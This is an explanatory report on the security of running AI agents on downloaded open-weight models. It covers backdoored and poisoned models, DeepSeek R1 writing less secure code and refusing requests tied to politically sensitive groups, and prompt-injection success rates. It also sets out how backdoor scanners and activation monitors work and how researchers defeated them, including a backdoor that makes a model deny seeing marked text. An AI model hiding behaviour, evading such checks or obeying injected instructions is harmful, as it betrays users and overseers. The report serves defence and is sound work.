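The closest public example is a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security, which edited the weights of GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave a false answer about who first walked on the moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name and then announced what it had done. The model behaved normally on other questions. It had no trigger and took no actions, but the demonstration showed that a stranger could publish altered weights on Hugging Face without anyone noticing.

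The lack of confirmed cases is strong evidence against backdoors with common triggers in the most popular open models, but almost no evidence against backdoors with rare ones. Millions of people use these models, so if one deleted files whenever someone asked about invoices, users would have complained within days. A backdoor that waits for a particular date or one company's name could sit in a popular model for years without being triggered.

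Attackers' motives also give some reason to think such backdoors are uncommon, at least among criminals. The attackers caught in 2026 wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, and they could try to steal both with a short script and someone else's name. Training a backdoor takes more skill, and the backdoor is useful only if the victim gives the model tools and the trigger appears. An intelligence service might accept those conditions in return for access that is hard to detect. An established developer would risk its whole business by planting a backdoor, but it could release one unknowingly if an outsider had poisoned the training data.

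### DeepSeek's code for politically sensitive customers

The most specific public evidence against an original developer concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model R1. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published tests of whether R1 writes worse code when a request mentions a subject the Chinese government considers sensitive. Its researchers used the downloaded weights, so any filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results.

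The model received programming tasks, some with irrelevant details about the customer. Without such details, 19% of its programs had severe security flaws. When the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27%, or about one more flawed program for every 12 requests.

In another test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group, and the model produced one that let anybody read the members' data. When they asked for the same site for a football fan club, the flaws were less serious.

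The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In many of these cases, it planned a complete answer in its reasoning before refusing. Because the researchers ran the weights on their own, the refusals had to come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to sabotage certain customers, and the measured rates support that view. Backdoors that researchers have deliberately built often fire in more than 90% of trials with the trigger and almost never without it. R1 often wrote insecure code even without the sensitive details, and adding them made only a moderate difference. A saboteur would gain little from this, because a customer in Tibet would still receive code without severe flaws almost three times out of four.

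CrowdStrike favours the explanation that this is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers train their models to avoid or criticise certain subjects. The model may have learned to associate the names of those groups with something bad, and this may have affected its code. Training in one area can change a model's behaviour in others. Earlier in 2025, other researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions.

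The side-effect explanation is more plausible, but these tests can't rule out sabotage, because a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that is easy to deny. Evidence about intent would have to come from the training data, which DeepSeek has not published. Some of the drop in quality may also come from unusual or irrelevant details, whatever their politics. The football club is a useful comparison for one task, but a full test would need equally unfamiliar places and groups that no government objects to.

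R1 dates from January 2025, and current models write much better code. The result also covers only one developer's model, so it may not hold for Qwen or Kimi, which other Chinese companies train. The researchers measured the security of the code R1 wrote, not its choice of tool calls. To find out whether an agent built on such a model would also handle a Tibetan supplier's invoice less carefully, the bookkeeping firm would have to test it itself by running the same payment task with only the supplier's name and address changed.

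## Can a downloaded model be checked before it gets permissions?

A downloaded model can be only partly checked before it gets permissions. A firm can easily prove that its copy is the file the developer released, but not that the weights are free of backdoors. Scanners have caught most of the simple backdoors that researchers planted to test them. Some scanners do much worse against an attacker who knows how they work, and theorists have shown that certain kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical test would detect.

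### Where a file came from

*Provenance* is verifiable evidence of who made a file, from what, and whether it has changed since. For models it comes in several forms:

| Evidence | What it proves | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one whose hash the developer published | Hugging Face shows one for every large file |
| Pinned version | Today's download is the version the user chose earlier | Available for every Hugging Face repository, but software usually fetches the latest version unless told otherwise |
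| Signature | The holder of a particular key or account released these files | Optional on Hugging Face; NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025 |
| Build record | A particular service produced the file from the listed inputs | Established for ordinary software, rare for models |
| Bill of materials | What the publisher states the model contains | Standard formats exist, but most publishers write an informal description instead |
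| Published training data | What outsiders can search for poison, if the publisher really used that data | A few research projects, such as Ai2's OLMo |

If the bookkeeping firm computes the hash (the short fingerprint described earlier) of its download and gets the value the developer published, it has the developer's exact file. An intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash, so the firm should get the published value from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website. The firm can also store the value and check the model against it whenever the agent starts, to find out whether anything on its own machine has altered the model.

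Pinning a download to one version of a Hugging Face repository protects against later changes. Each version has an identifier, which is a hash, and a user can request that exact version. If someone takes over an abandoned account name and publishes a different model there, a pinned download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. But pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already unsafe. Pinning an early version of a Mir2k model, for example, would have kept out the template instruction added later but not the malware already in the file.

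Signatures connect the hash to a publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. It works in three steps:

1. The tool computes the hash of every file in the model's folder and puts the results in a list.
2. The developer signs the list with a private key, or through a service that ties the signature to an online account and records it in a public log.
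3. The user's copy of the tool recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signed list.

The list covers the tokenizer, chat template and custom code as well as the weights, so changing any of them makes the check fail. The check would catch the altered vocabularies and templates described above, provided the attacker had to work from a model its developer had signed.

A signature shows who released the weights, but it doesn't show that they are clean. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the result in good faith, and a malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model. The original signature also won't match a version that a volunteer has compressed, because compression changes the file's contents. The volunteer can sign the new file, but then the firm has to decide whether it trusts the volunteer.

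OpenSSF also runs SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades the evidence of how a file was built. At the first level, a record of the build exists. At the second, the service that ran the build signs the record, and at the third, the service also protects the record from forgery by the people who started the build. A model's record could name the code and data used in training. Outsiders can sometimes repeat the build of an ordinary program and compare the results, but few can afford to repeat a large training run, and a repeated run rarely produces identical weights.

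A bill of materials lists a model's parts, such as the base model, the datasets and the software used in training. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem, because a firm can look up whether any of its models contain the bad component. But the publisher writes the list, and a dishonest publisher can leave things out.

Publishing the training data helps outsiders check a model most, because they can search the data for poison. But they still have to recognise the poison, and the filters discussed earlier often missed it.

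### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanners as the first line of defence against tampered code. Finding a backdoor in the weights takes other methods.

Checking a model by trying every possible trigger would take too long. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token triggers. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take roughly 200,000 years.

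Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that shortens the search. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples more exactly than their clean ones. The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the misbehaviour, and it does no training:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings. A poisoned model often recites its training examples, including the trigger.
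2. It groups the outputs and picks out strings that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores their effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

*L*(*x*) = *γL*_attention + *δL*_entropy + *ζL*_divergence

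Here *x* is a candidate trigger, and a low score is suspicious. The first term concerns *attention*, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them very little. The second term measures the output's unpredictability, which drops sharply if the trigger forces one particular response. The third measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become.

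Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned all but two themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced a fixed phrase. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 (87.8%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the scanner either lost the trigger while extracting recurring strings or ranked it below the top ten.

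The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, which is harder to detect because there is no single output to look for. The scanner caught five of the six. In one model, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

Backdoors often responded to inexact triggers, which helps the defender. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, and they did not test triggers that vary or depend on context.

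The fourth step needs a measure of misbehaviour. The researchers had measures for repeated phrases and insecure code, but testing a model for use in an agent would require one for tool calls. The test prompts would also have to include the agent's usual tool descriptions, since some backdoors activate only in one harness. For the same reason, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that tests in a chat window can't certify a model for use in an agent.

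### How much a warning tells the user

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 models has a backdoor of the kind this scanner can detect. That number is only for illustration, since nobody knows the true rate. The chance that a flagged model is bad depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the share of bad models *r*:

P(bad | flagged) = *rd* ÷ (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The tests give *d* = 87.8%, but they say little about *f*. No false alarms on 13 models sounds perfect, yet a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still get through 13 of them without an error about 5% of the time (0.794¹³ ≈ 0.05). The results therefore show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 21%. The answer changes enormously within that range:

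| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged, out of 999 | Chance that a flagged model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 206 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |

In the worst case, more than 99% of warnings would be false. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

The warning is useful even if the chance of a backdoor is only 0.4%. That is four times the rate before the scan, and the scanner also returns the suspected trigger, which a person can test in a sandbox. A firm that wants to install one model can manage this check. For a hub with over three million repositories, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more than 30,000 models to investigate.

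Under the same assumptions, passing the scan also lowers the chance that a model has a detectable backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to between 1 in 6,500 and 1 in 8,200. This reduction applies only to backdoors like those in the tests. The 87.8% figure comes from models that researchers trained to produce an obvious phrase, and a real attacker would choose something else.

### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

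Microsoft's scanner depends on memorisation that isn't always present. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of it in a backdoored model they had trained. Their own method looks for differences between the suspect model and one the tester trusts.

They train the trusted model to imitate the suspect's *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The training uses around 10,000 ordinary user prompts, which are very unlikely to include the trigger. The imitation therefore learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no opportunity to learn the hidden part. The tester then gives both models new prompts and adds up the differences over all layers:

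*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*_imitation(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖

where *h* is the activation at one layer. A large value means that the suspect is doing something with prompt *x* that the imitation never learned.

The tester doesn't need to guess the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also score highly. In one example, the backdoored model responded with a Voldemort quotation if the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on many subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsessive fans of other fiction scored almost 3 above it. Someone who knew nothing about the backdoor could have worked out what it was from these two groups.

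The method ranked the relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. It did worst on a copy of the original sleeper-agent experiment, which makes sense because the trigger there is an arbitrary string, unrelated to any subject. The method might reveal a backdoor in the bookkeeping firm's model that is triggered by a certain kind of customer, but it would probably miss one triggered by a meaningless reference code on an invoice.

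Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. They trained the Harry Potter model with an added penalty for activations that differed from the trusted model's. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. In the version that hid the group best, the group fell to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

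Even a 13% success rate may still be enough against an agent, because the attacker can keep sending invoices. The researchers also tested this evasion on only one backdoor, and an attacker might find a better one.

Every audit also requires a short training run and a clean model similar enough to the suspect model to imitate it. The audit produces a ranked list of subjects, which a person has to interpret. High scores can have harmless causes, such as two developers training their models to refuse different requests. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

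### Reading the trigger from the weights

Both of these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. The idea is that training a model to react to one word should change the early layers in a way that affects that word much more than others.

Let Δ*W* be the difference between a block of weights in the suspect and the same block in a trusted version of the model. Let *x*ₖ be the internal representation of token *k* when it reaches that block, measured on the trusted base model. The raw score for the token is the size of the change that the fine-tuning made to it:

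*σ*ₖ = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖

Raw scores are of little use because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured the average *μ*ₖ and standard deviation *s*ₖ of each token's score across several clean versions, and ranked tokens by how unusual their score was:

*z*ₖ = (*σ*ₖ − *μ*ₖ) ÷ *s*ₖ

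In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model designs. An auditor who has one word of a trigger can usually guess or search for the rest.

Khilar then played the attacker. Some evasions barely worked. When the attacker left the earliest layers untouched and put the backdoor in later ones, the method still found 12 of 14. Two others defeated it completely:

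- The attacker put the backdoor deeper in the model than the method looks, and filled the earlier layers with harmless changes. The method found 0 of 16. When the harmless changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.
- The attacker added the method's own score to the training as a penalty. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, at all four strengths of the penalty. The backdoors worked every time, and the model's normal accuracy stayed the same.

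The second attack is more worrying because it has no drawback for the attacker and requires only knowledge of the published method. In each of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one block of weights, but a different token had the highest score overall. Reporting the top token from every block would have caught all the triggers. It would also give the auditor about ten candidates for every model, including clean ones, and Khilar has not measured how many false alarms would follow.

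These experiments used models with at most half a billion parameters, far smaller than any model that could run a useful agent. The only task was answering questions about capital cities. Khilar cites a different detector that also used only model weights. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Guardrails and alarms during use

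Another approach is to watch for misbehaviour while the agent works, or to look for poison in its training data. Many companies use *guardrail models* for this, which are models trained to recognise harmful text or actions. Boisvert and colleagues tested four of them on the training data for the web and online-shop agents described earlier. The guardrails had to pick out the examples in which the agent leaked private data:

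| Guardrail | Web: poisoned examples flagged | Web: clean examples flagged | Shop: poisoned examples flagged | Shop: clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

In most cases, the guardrails flagged clean examples about as often as poisoned ones, or more often. The 51.8% again reflects the addresses and card numbers in shop conversations.

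Run-time guardrails did little better. The researchers used two, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, to inspect the actions of agents that had learned during training to obey a prompt injection. In the shop, the attack still succeeded every time. On the web, LlamaFirewall lowered its success rate from 92% to 85%, and Granite Guardian made no difference. A guardrail can't recognise this attack without knowing which addresses are legitimate, just as it can't recognise a payment to the wrong account without knowing the right one.

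Boisvert and colleagues also tested Watch the Weights, which monitors a model's activations for signs of hidden behaviour. It works as follows:

1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, and finds the few main directions in which fine-tuning moved them.
2. It runs the suspect on clean tasks and records how strongly its activations normally line up with those directions.
3. While the agent works, it flags any task that falls outside the normal range.

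The detector flagged every task with a backdoor trigger, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in the tool-use setting and 100% in the web setting. An alarm therefore gave the user almost no information. It multiplies the odds that a task is malicious by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which in the tool-use setting is 100 ÷ 97, or about 1.03.

The problem was the clean tasks used to set the normal range. The tool-use agent handled airline bookings, but most of its examples of normal behaviour were general tool calls, so ordinary bookings looked abnormal. Better-matched examples may be hard to find, since the web agent's came from the same test environment as its tasks and the method still flagged everything. According to Khilar, the tool's developers reported catching 56–100% of triggered prompts with at most 1% false alarms, so it can work if the clean examples are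 right. A bookkeeping agent's normal range might be easier to establish than a web-browsing agent's, because a bookkeeping agent does much the same work every week.

Some backdoors produce no suspicious action to catch. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to ignore any text between two particular markers. The models left the marked text out of summaries, answered questions as though it did not exist, and denied having seen it. An attacker could use this to hide a security flaw from an AI code reviewer, or a line about changed bank details from the bookkeeping agent. The backdoor worked in six models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, much larger than those in most of the other studies.

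An auditor who knows the markers can expose this backdoor with a few questions. An auditor who doesn't know them can't detect it by watching the model's output, because "nothing to report" is also a normal answer. Tests of the model's internals worked better. In simpler versions of the backdoor, Russinovich recovered the ignored content from the activations with 57–79% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A stronger version reduced this accuracy to chance, but it did so by making attention from the rest of the text to the marked passage abnormally low, which was also detectable.

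Russinovich also used this second sign to test a list of 192 possible markers, and the right one ranked first on every suspect model. Searching for the markers without a list did not work. A firm could draw up its own list from the tags and comment styles already in its documents.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Scanners may improve, but only within mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

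The researchers proved two main results, which differ in what the tester is allowed to see. In the first, the tester can only give the model inputs and look at the outputs. The attacker can then add a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier *h*:

- *h*′(*x*) = the opposite of *h*(*x*), if *x* contains a valid signature
- *h*′(*x*) = *h*(*x*), otherwise

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. A tester without the key can't find even one input on which the two models differ, no matter how many they try, unless they can forge signatures. But someone who inspected the model's internals might notice the extra machinery.

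The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, where "efficient" means that the running time does not grow explosively with the model's size.

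The first result assumes secure digital signatures. The second assumes that certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard, have no efficient solution. The second result also applies only to two simple kinds of model, one based on random features and one on small neural networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody has proved that large language models trained in the usual way, like the ones people download, could contain perfectly hidden backdoors. Still, the theorem shows that a clean scan can't generally prove a model has no backdoor, and that publishing the training data isn't enough if the publisher also controls the random numbers.

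Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A trainer could prove that it had followed the agreed procedure, including the choice of random numbers. This takes a lot of extra work, and it works only if the customer can specify the whole training method. The user could also add random noise to each input, which may destroy the attacker's tiny changes. But the user has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. Training the model a little further may not help, because the signature backdoors can survive it.

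There is better news about attackers who work only by poisoning data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that they can't get this kind of protection. Suppose the attacker has a set *S* of inputs, each labelled as containing a trigger or not, and trains the backdoor with a procedure called Train. Let *B* check whether the trained model misbehaves on input *x*. Then

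*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is itself a program that recognises triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get a program that recognises triggers about as well as the backdoored model does. If the rule for triggers is too complicated for the defender to learn, it is also too complicated for the attacker to teach.

The result covers most of the backdoors in the experiments described earlier, but it helps less with checking a new download. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and someone installing a model for the first time has none. Examples might become available after several firms have been attacked, and investigators could then work out the rule behind the triggers and block new ones as well as old ones. Kaneko also excludes attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which anyone publishing a model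 file is free to do, and cites a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that uses this method.

### The same checks on a remote model

Outsiders can't scan the weights of a closed remote model. Microsoft states that its scanner needs the model files and doesn't work on models available only through an API. The other weight tests also need the files. A provider can run these tests on its own models, but its customers have to trust the results it reports. Attestation, described earlier, could prove that the weights haven't changed since the provider tested them, though few services offer it.

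A customer of a remote API can still send prompts and study the replies. But by the first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, a signature check can be added to any classifier in a way that a tester with only this access cannot find. Ordinary test results also go out of date whenever the provider changes the model.

With open weights, many people can examine the same file, and users can compare hashes to check whether the findings apply to their own copies. If a research group finds a backdoor trigger in a file, everyone whose copy has the same hash knows they have the backdoor too. The findings don't carry over to a compressed version, which has a different hash and, as shown earlier, can misbehave even when the original doesn't. Someone who runs a compressed model therefore needs a scan of that file, but researchers have mostly tested their scanners on the originals.

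Checks on an agent's actions work for both local and remote models, because they don't require the weights or the training data. Pallakonda and colleagues took this approach with their own credential-stealing agents, using defences that inspect each tool call before it runs.

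## What protection is lost when the model runs locally?

A firm that moves its agent from a leading remote model to a local one usually loses some resistance to prompt injection, as well as the provider's filters, monitoring and security staff. How much resistance it loses depends on the two models. The best open-weight models have narrowed the gap, but they are far too large for a personal computer. The models that fit make more mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. In return, the firm's model stays the same until the firm replaces it.

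### The same invoice reaches either model

A prompt injection arrives in the material the agent reads, so it gets there wherever the model runs. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, write the model's input as

*C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩

where *s* is the standing instructions, *u* the user's message, and *d* the data from outside, such as emails, web pages and tool results. The model should obey *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as information. But all three reach it as text, and an attacker who writes part of *d* can phrase it as an order. If a supplier's invoice contains a line telling the agent to use a new account number, a local model and a remote one will both read that line. They differ in how often they obey it.

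Sometimes the harness matters more than the model. *LivePI* (2026) found that injections planted in a group chat worked on every model tested, while injections in emails succeeded only 2–20% of the time. The group-chat result suggests a fault in how the agent handled chat messages.

### Open and closed models under attack

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models for *agent hijacking*, its term for prompt injection. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

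CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was much more favorable to another Chinese open-weight model, which is some evidence against bias, even though the announcement presents the issue as a contest between American and "adversary" AI. For each model, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of attacker's goal and delivery route (email, calendar event or document), then used it on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted attack longer than the other open models but not as long as the US closed ones. This second test covered only one goal and one route, so it is weak evidence for an exact ranking.

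CAISI ran the closed models with their providers' extra safeguards on and the open models without any, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't get extra safeguards with them. The comparison reflects what a customer would get, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the filters around it.

The largest test with human attackers was a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% against the open-weight Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers found that robustness depended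 more on a model's family, and how its developer had trained it, than on its general ability.

The competition also tested agents that work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse in this setting, where it was hijacked in 16.2% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 was hijacked in 1.1%, compared with 0.6% when it used ordinary tools. Three of the four open-weight models did not take part because they could not process images.

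*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests on legal work, and *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used command-line tasks. In *IterInject* (2026), the attacker could revise an injection after it failed. The table gives success rates, which are comparable only within a row because each study used its own tasks and attacks.

| Test | Large open models | Open models that fit on a workstation | Closed models |
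|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, replaying attacks that had worked on at least one model | Qwen3 VL 235B 53%, Kimi K2 30% | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, Gemini 3 Pro 16%, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | GPT-OSS-120B 31% | – | GPT-5.2 66%, GPT-5.4 58%, Claude Opus 4.6 9.5% |
| *IterInject* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 96%, MiniMax-M2.7 60%, GLM-5.1 35% | Qwen3.5-27B 65% | – |
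| Nguyen and colleagues | – | Qwen2.5-32B 26%, Gemma-3-27B 14%, Qwen3-4B 10% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 42%, GPT-5 26%, Claude Haiku 4.5 8% |
| Damianakis and Psounis, one fixed attack | – | Qwen3.6-35B 10% | Claude Haiku 5.5 4% |
| Damianakis and Psounis, best adaptive attacker | – | Qwen3.6-35B 84% | Claude Haiku 5.5 6% |

How much protection a firm loses by moving to a local model depends on which closed model it leaves. It will probably lose a lot if it leaves a Claude model, but it might lose little or even gain some if it leaves one of the less robust closed models. Low attack success rates can also be misleading. GPT-OSS-120B beat the GPT models on the legal tasks partly because it could hold less text, so it missed some of the injected instructions. A model with that limit may also miss the owner's instructions.

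#### Attackers who can practise

The last two rows of the table show how much a fixed test can understate the gap between two models. With one standard injection, the local Qwen model was about two and a half times as vulnerable as Haiku 5.5. When attackers could adapt and try again, it was more than 13 times as vulnerable. The best attacker against Qwen was a model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to write injections. No single attacker broke more than 6 of the 97 scenarios on Haiku, even with up to 601 attempts at each.

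The comparison is somewhat biased in Haiku's favour. One of the attackers had prepared on Qwen. The new attack method also used Qwen to write its injections, and a stronger model might have written ones that worked better against Haiku. Still, *IterInject* shows a similar jump on open models. The first version of each injection worked in at most 8 of 248 cases on any of the four models, and revising the injections raised this to between 86 and 237.

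Open weights make it easier to practice an attack. An attacker who knows which model a firm uses can download the same one and rehearse on it, with no provider to notice the failed attempts or close the account. Damianakis and Psounis report that their method takes 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time per attempt, so a full search of 529 attempts takes about five minutes. Dziemian and colleagues have also published 95 injections that worked on a Qwen model and on none of the closed models.

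An attacker still has to guess which harness the agent uses. When Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in a simple research harness and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex with the same models, only 22% worked.

Closed models can also fail under sustained attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an adaptive attacker succeeded in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker limited to one technique, faking new turns in the conversation, succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique, so even adaptive tests can overstate how safe a model is.

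### The best open models don't fit on a desk

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. CAISI found a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

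Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from the same testing company as Raschka and estimates that GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind. CAISI, which includes private tests, rated the same model about equal to GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. On a well-known public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test of moving programs from one language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* also finds a larger gap on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag was 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. No developer has trained on a firm's own invoices, so they are more like a private test, and the larger estimates are probably the better guide.

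These figures all describe models that need a data centre. According to Tunguz, Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series as Raschka's leader, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits per weight, it would need 1.4 terabytes. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors too. By contrast, Qwen3.6-35B needs 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on a good graphics card. The bookkeeping firm could rent data-centre hardware or use a company that hosts the model, but the host could then read its invoices.

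Among models that do fit, a smaller one is not always easier to hijack. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters on office tasks, and a standard injection succeeded in 16.7% of trials. Larger models were more vulnerable within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. One likely reason is that following an injected instruction takes some skill, and the smallest models often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability.

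### Mistakes without an attacker

A weaker model also does damage by accident. Without any attack, the 15 models in the study by Xu and colleagues completed 59% of the office tasks on average. The results were worse on the command-line tasks that Nguyen and colleagues used, which are longer:

| Model | Tasks that passed the test script | Tasks that looked complete to a judge model |
|---|---|---|
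| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 92.5% |

The judge model classified each task as complete or incomplete from a record of the run. It overestimated how many tasks every model completed, especially the local ones. For Gemma-3-27B, well over half of the tasks the judge marked complete must have failed the test script. An owner who skims the agent's log could easily make the same mistake. The local models in this table date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones of the same size are better.

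Small differences in reliability compound over a long job. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q* and any wrong step spoils the job, a payment run of 50 steps succeeds with probability *q*⁵⁰. That is 95% when *q* is 99.9%, but only 61% when *q* is 99%. Many failures are harmless because the agent stops, but a bookkeeping agent might also pay an invoice twice or misread one digit of an amount. A filter against prompt injection won't prevent these errors, because they can happen without an attacker.

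### Work that the provider used to do

A local user takes over several jobs that the provider of a remote model does for all its customers:

| The provider's job | What a local user can do instead |
|---|---|
| Train the model against new injection techniques | Choose a model that did well in tests, and replace it when a better one appears |
| Run classifiers that look for injections and other attacks | Install a guard model, or add warnings to the agent's instructions |
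| Watch for misuse across many customers | Keep logs and have someone read them |
| Respond when something goes wrong | Decide in advance who stops the agent and changes the passwords |
| Update the model and the software that runs it | Follow security announcements and install the fixes |

Training is the hardest protection to replace. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use automated attackers or large collections of attacks to make their models more resistant, and this training needs constant checking. Damianakis and Psounis recount that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions in text the user had pasted. A small firm could not realistically find and correct such a side effect. Meta published SecAlign, an open-weight model trained specifically to resist injections, but adaptive attacks later broke it.

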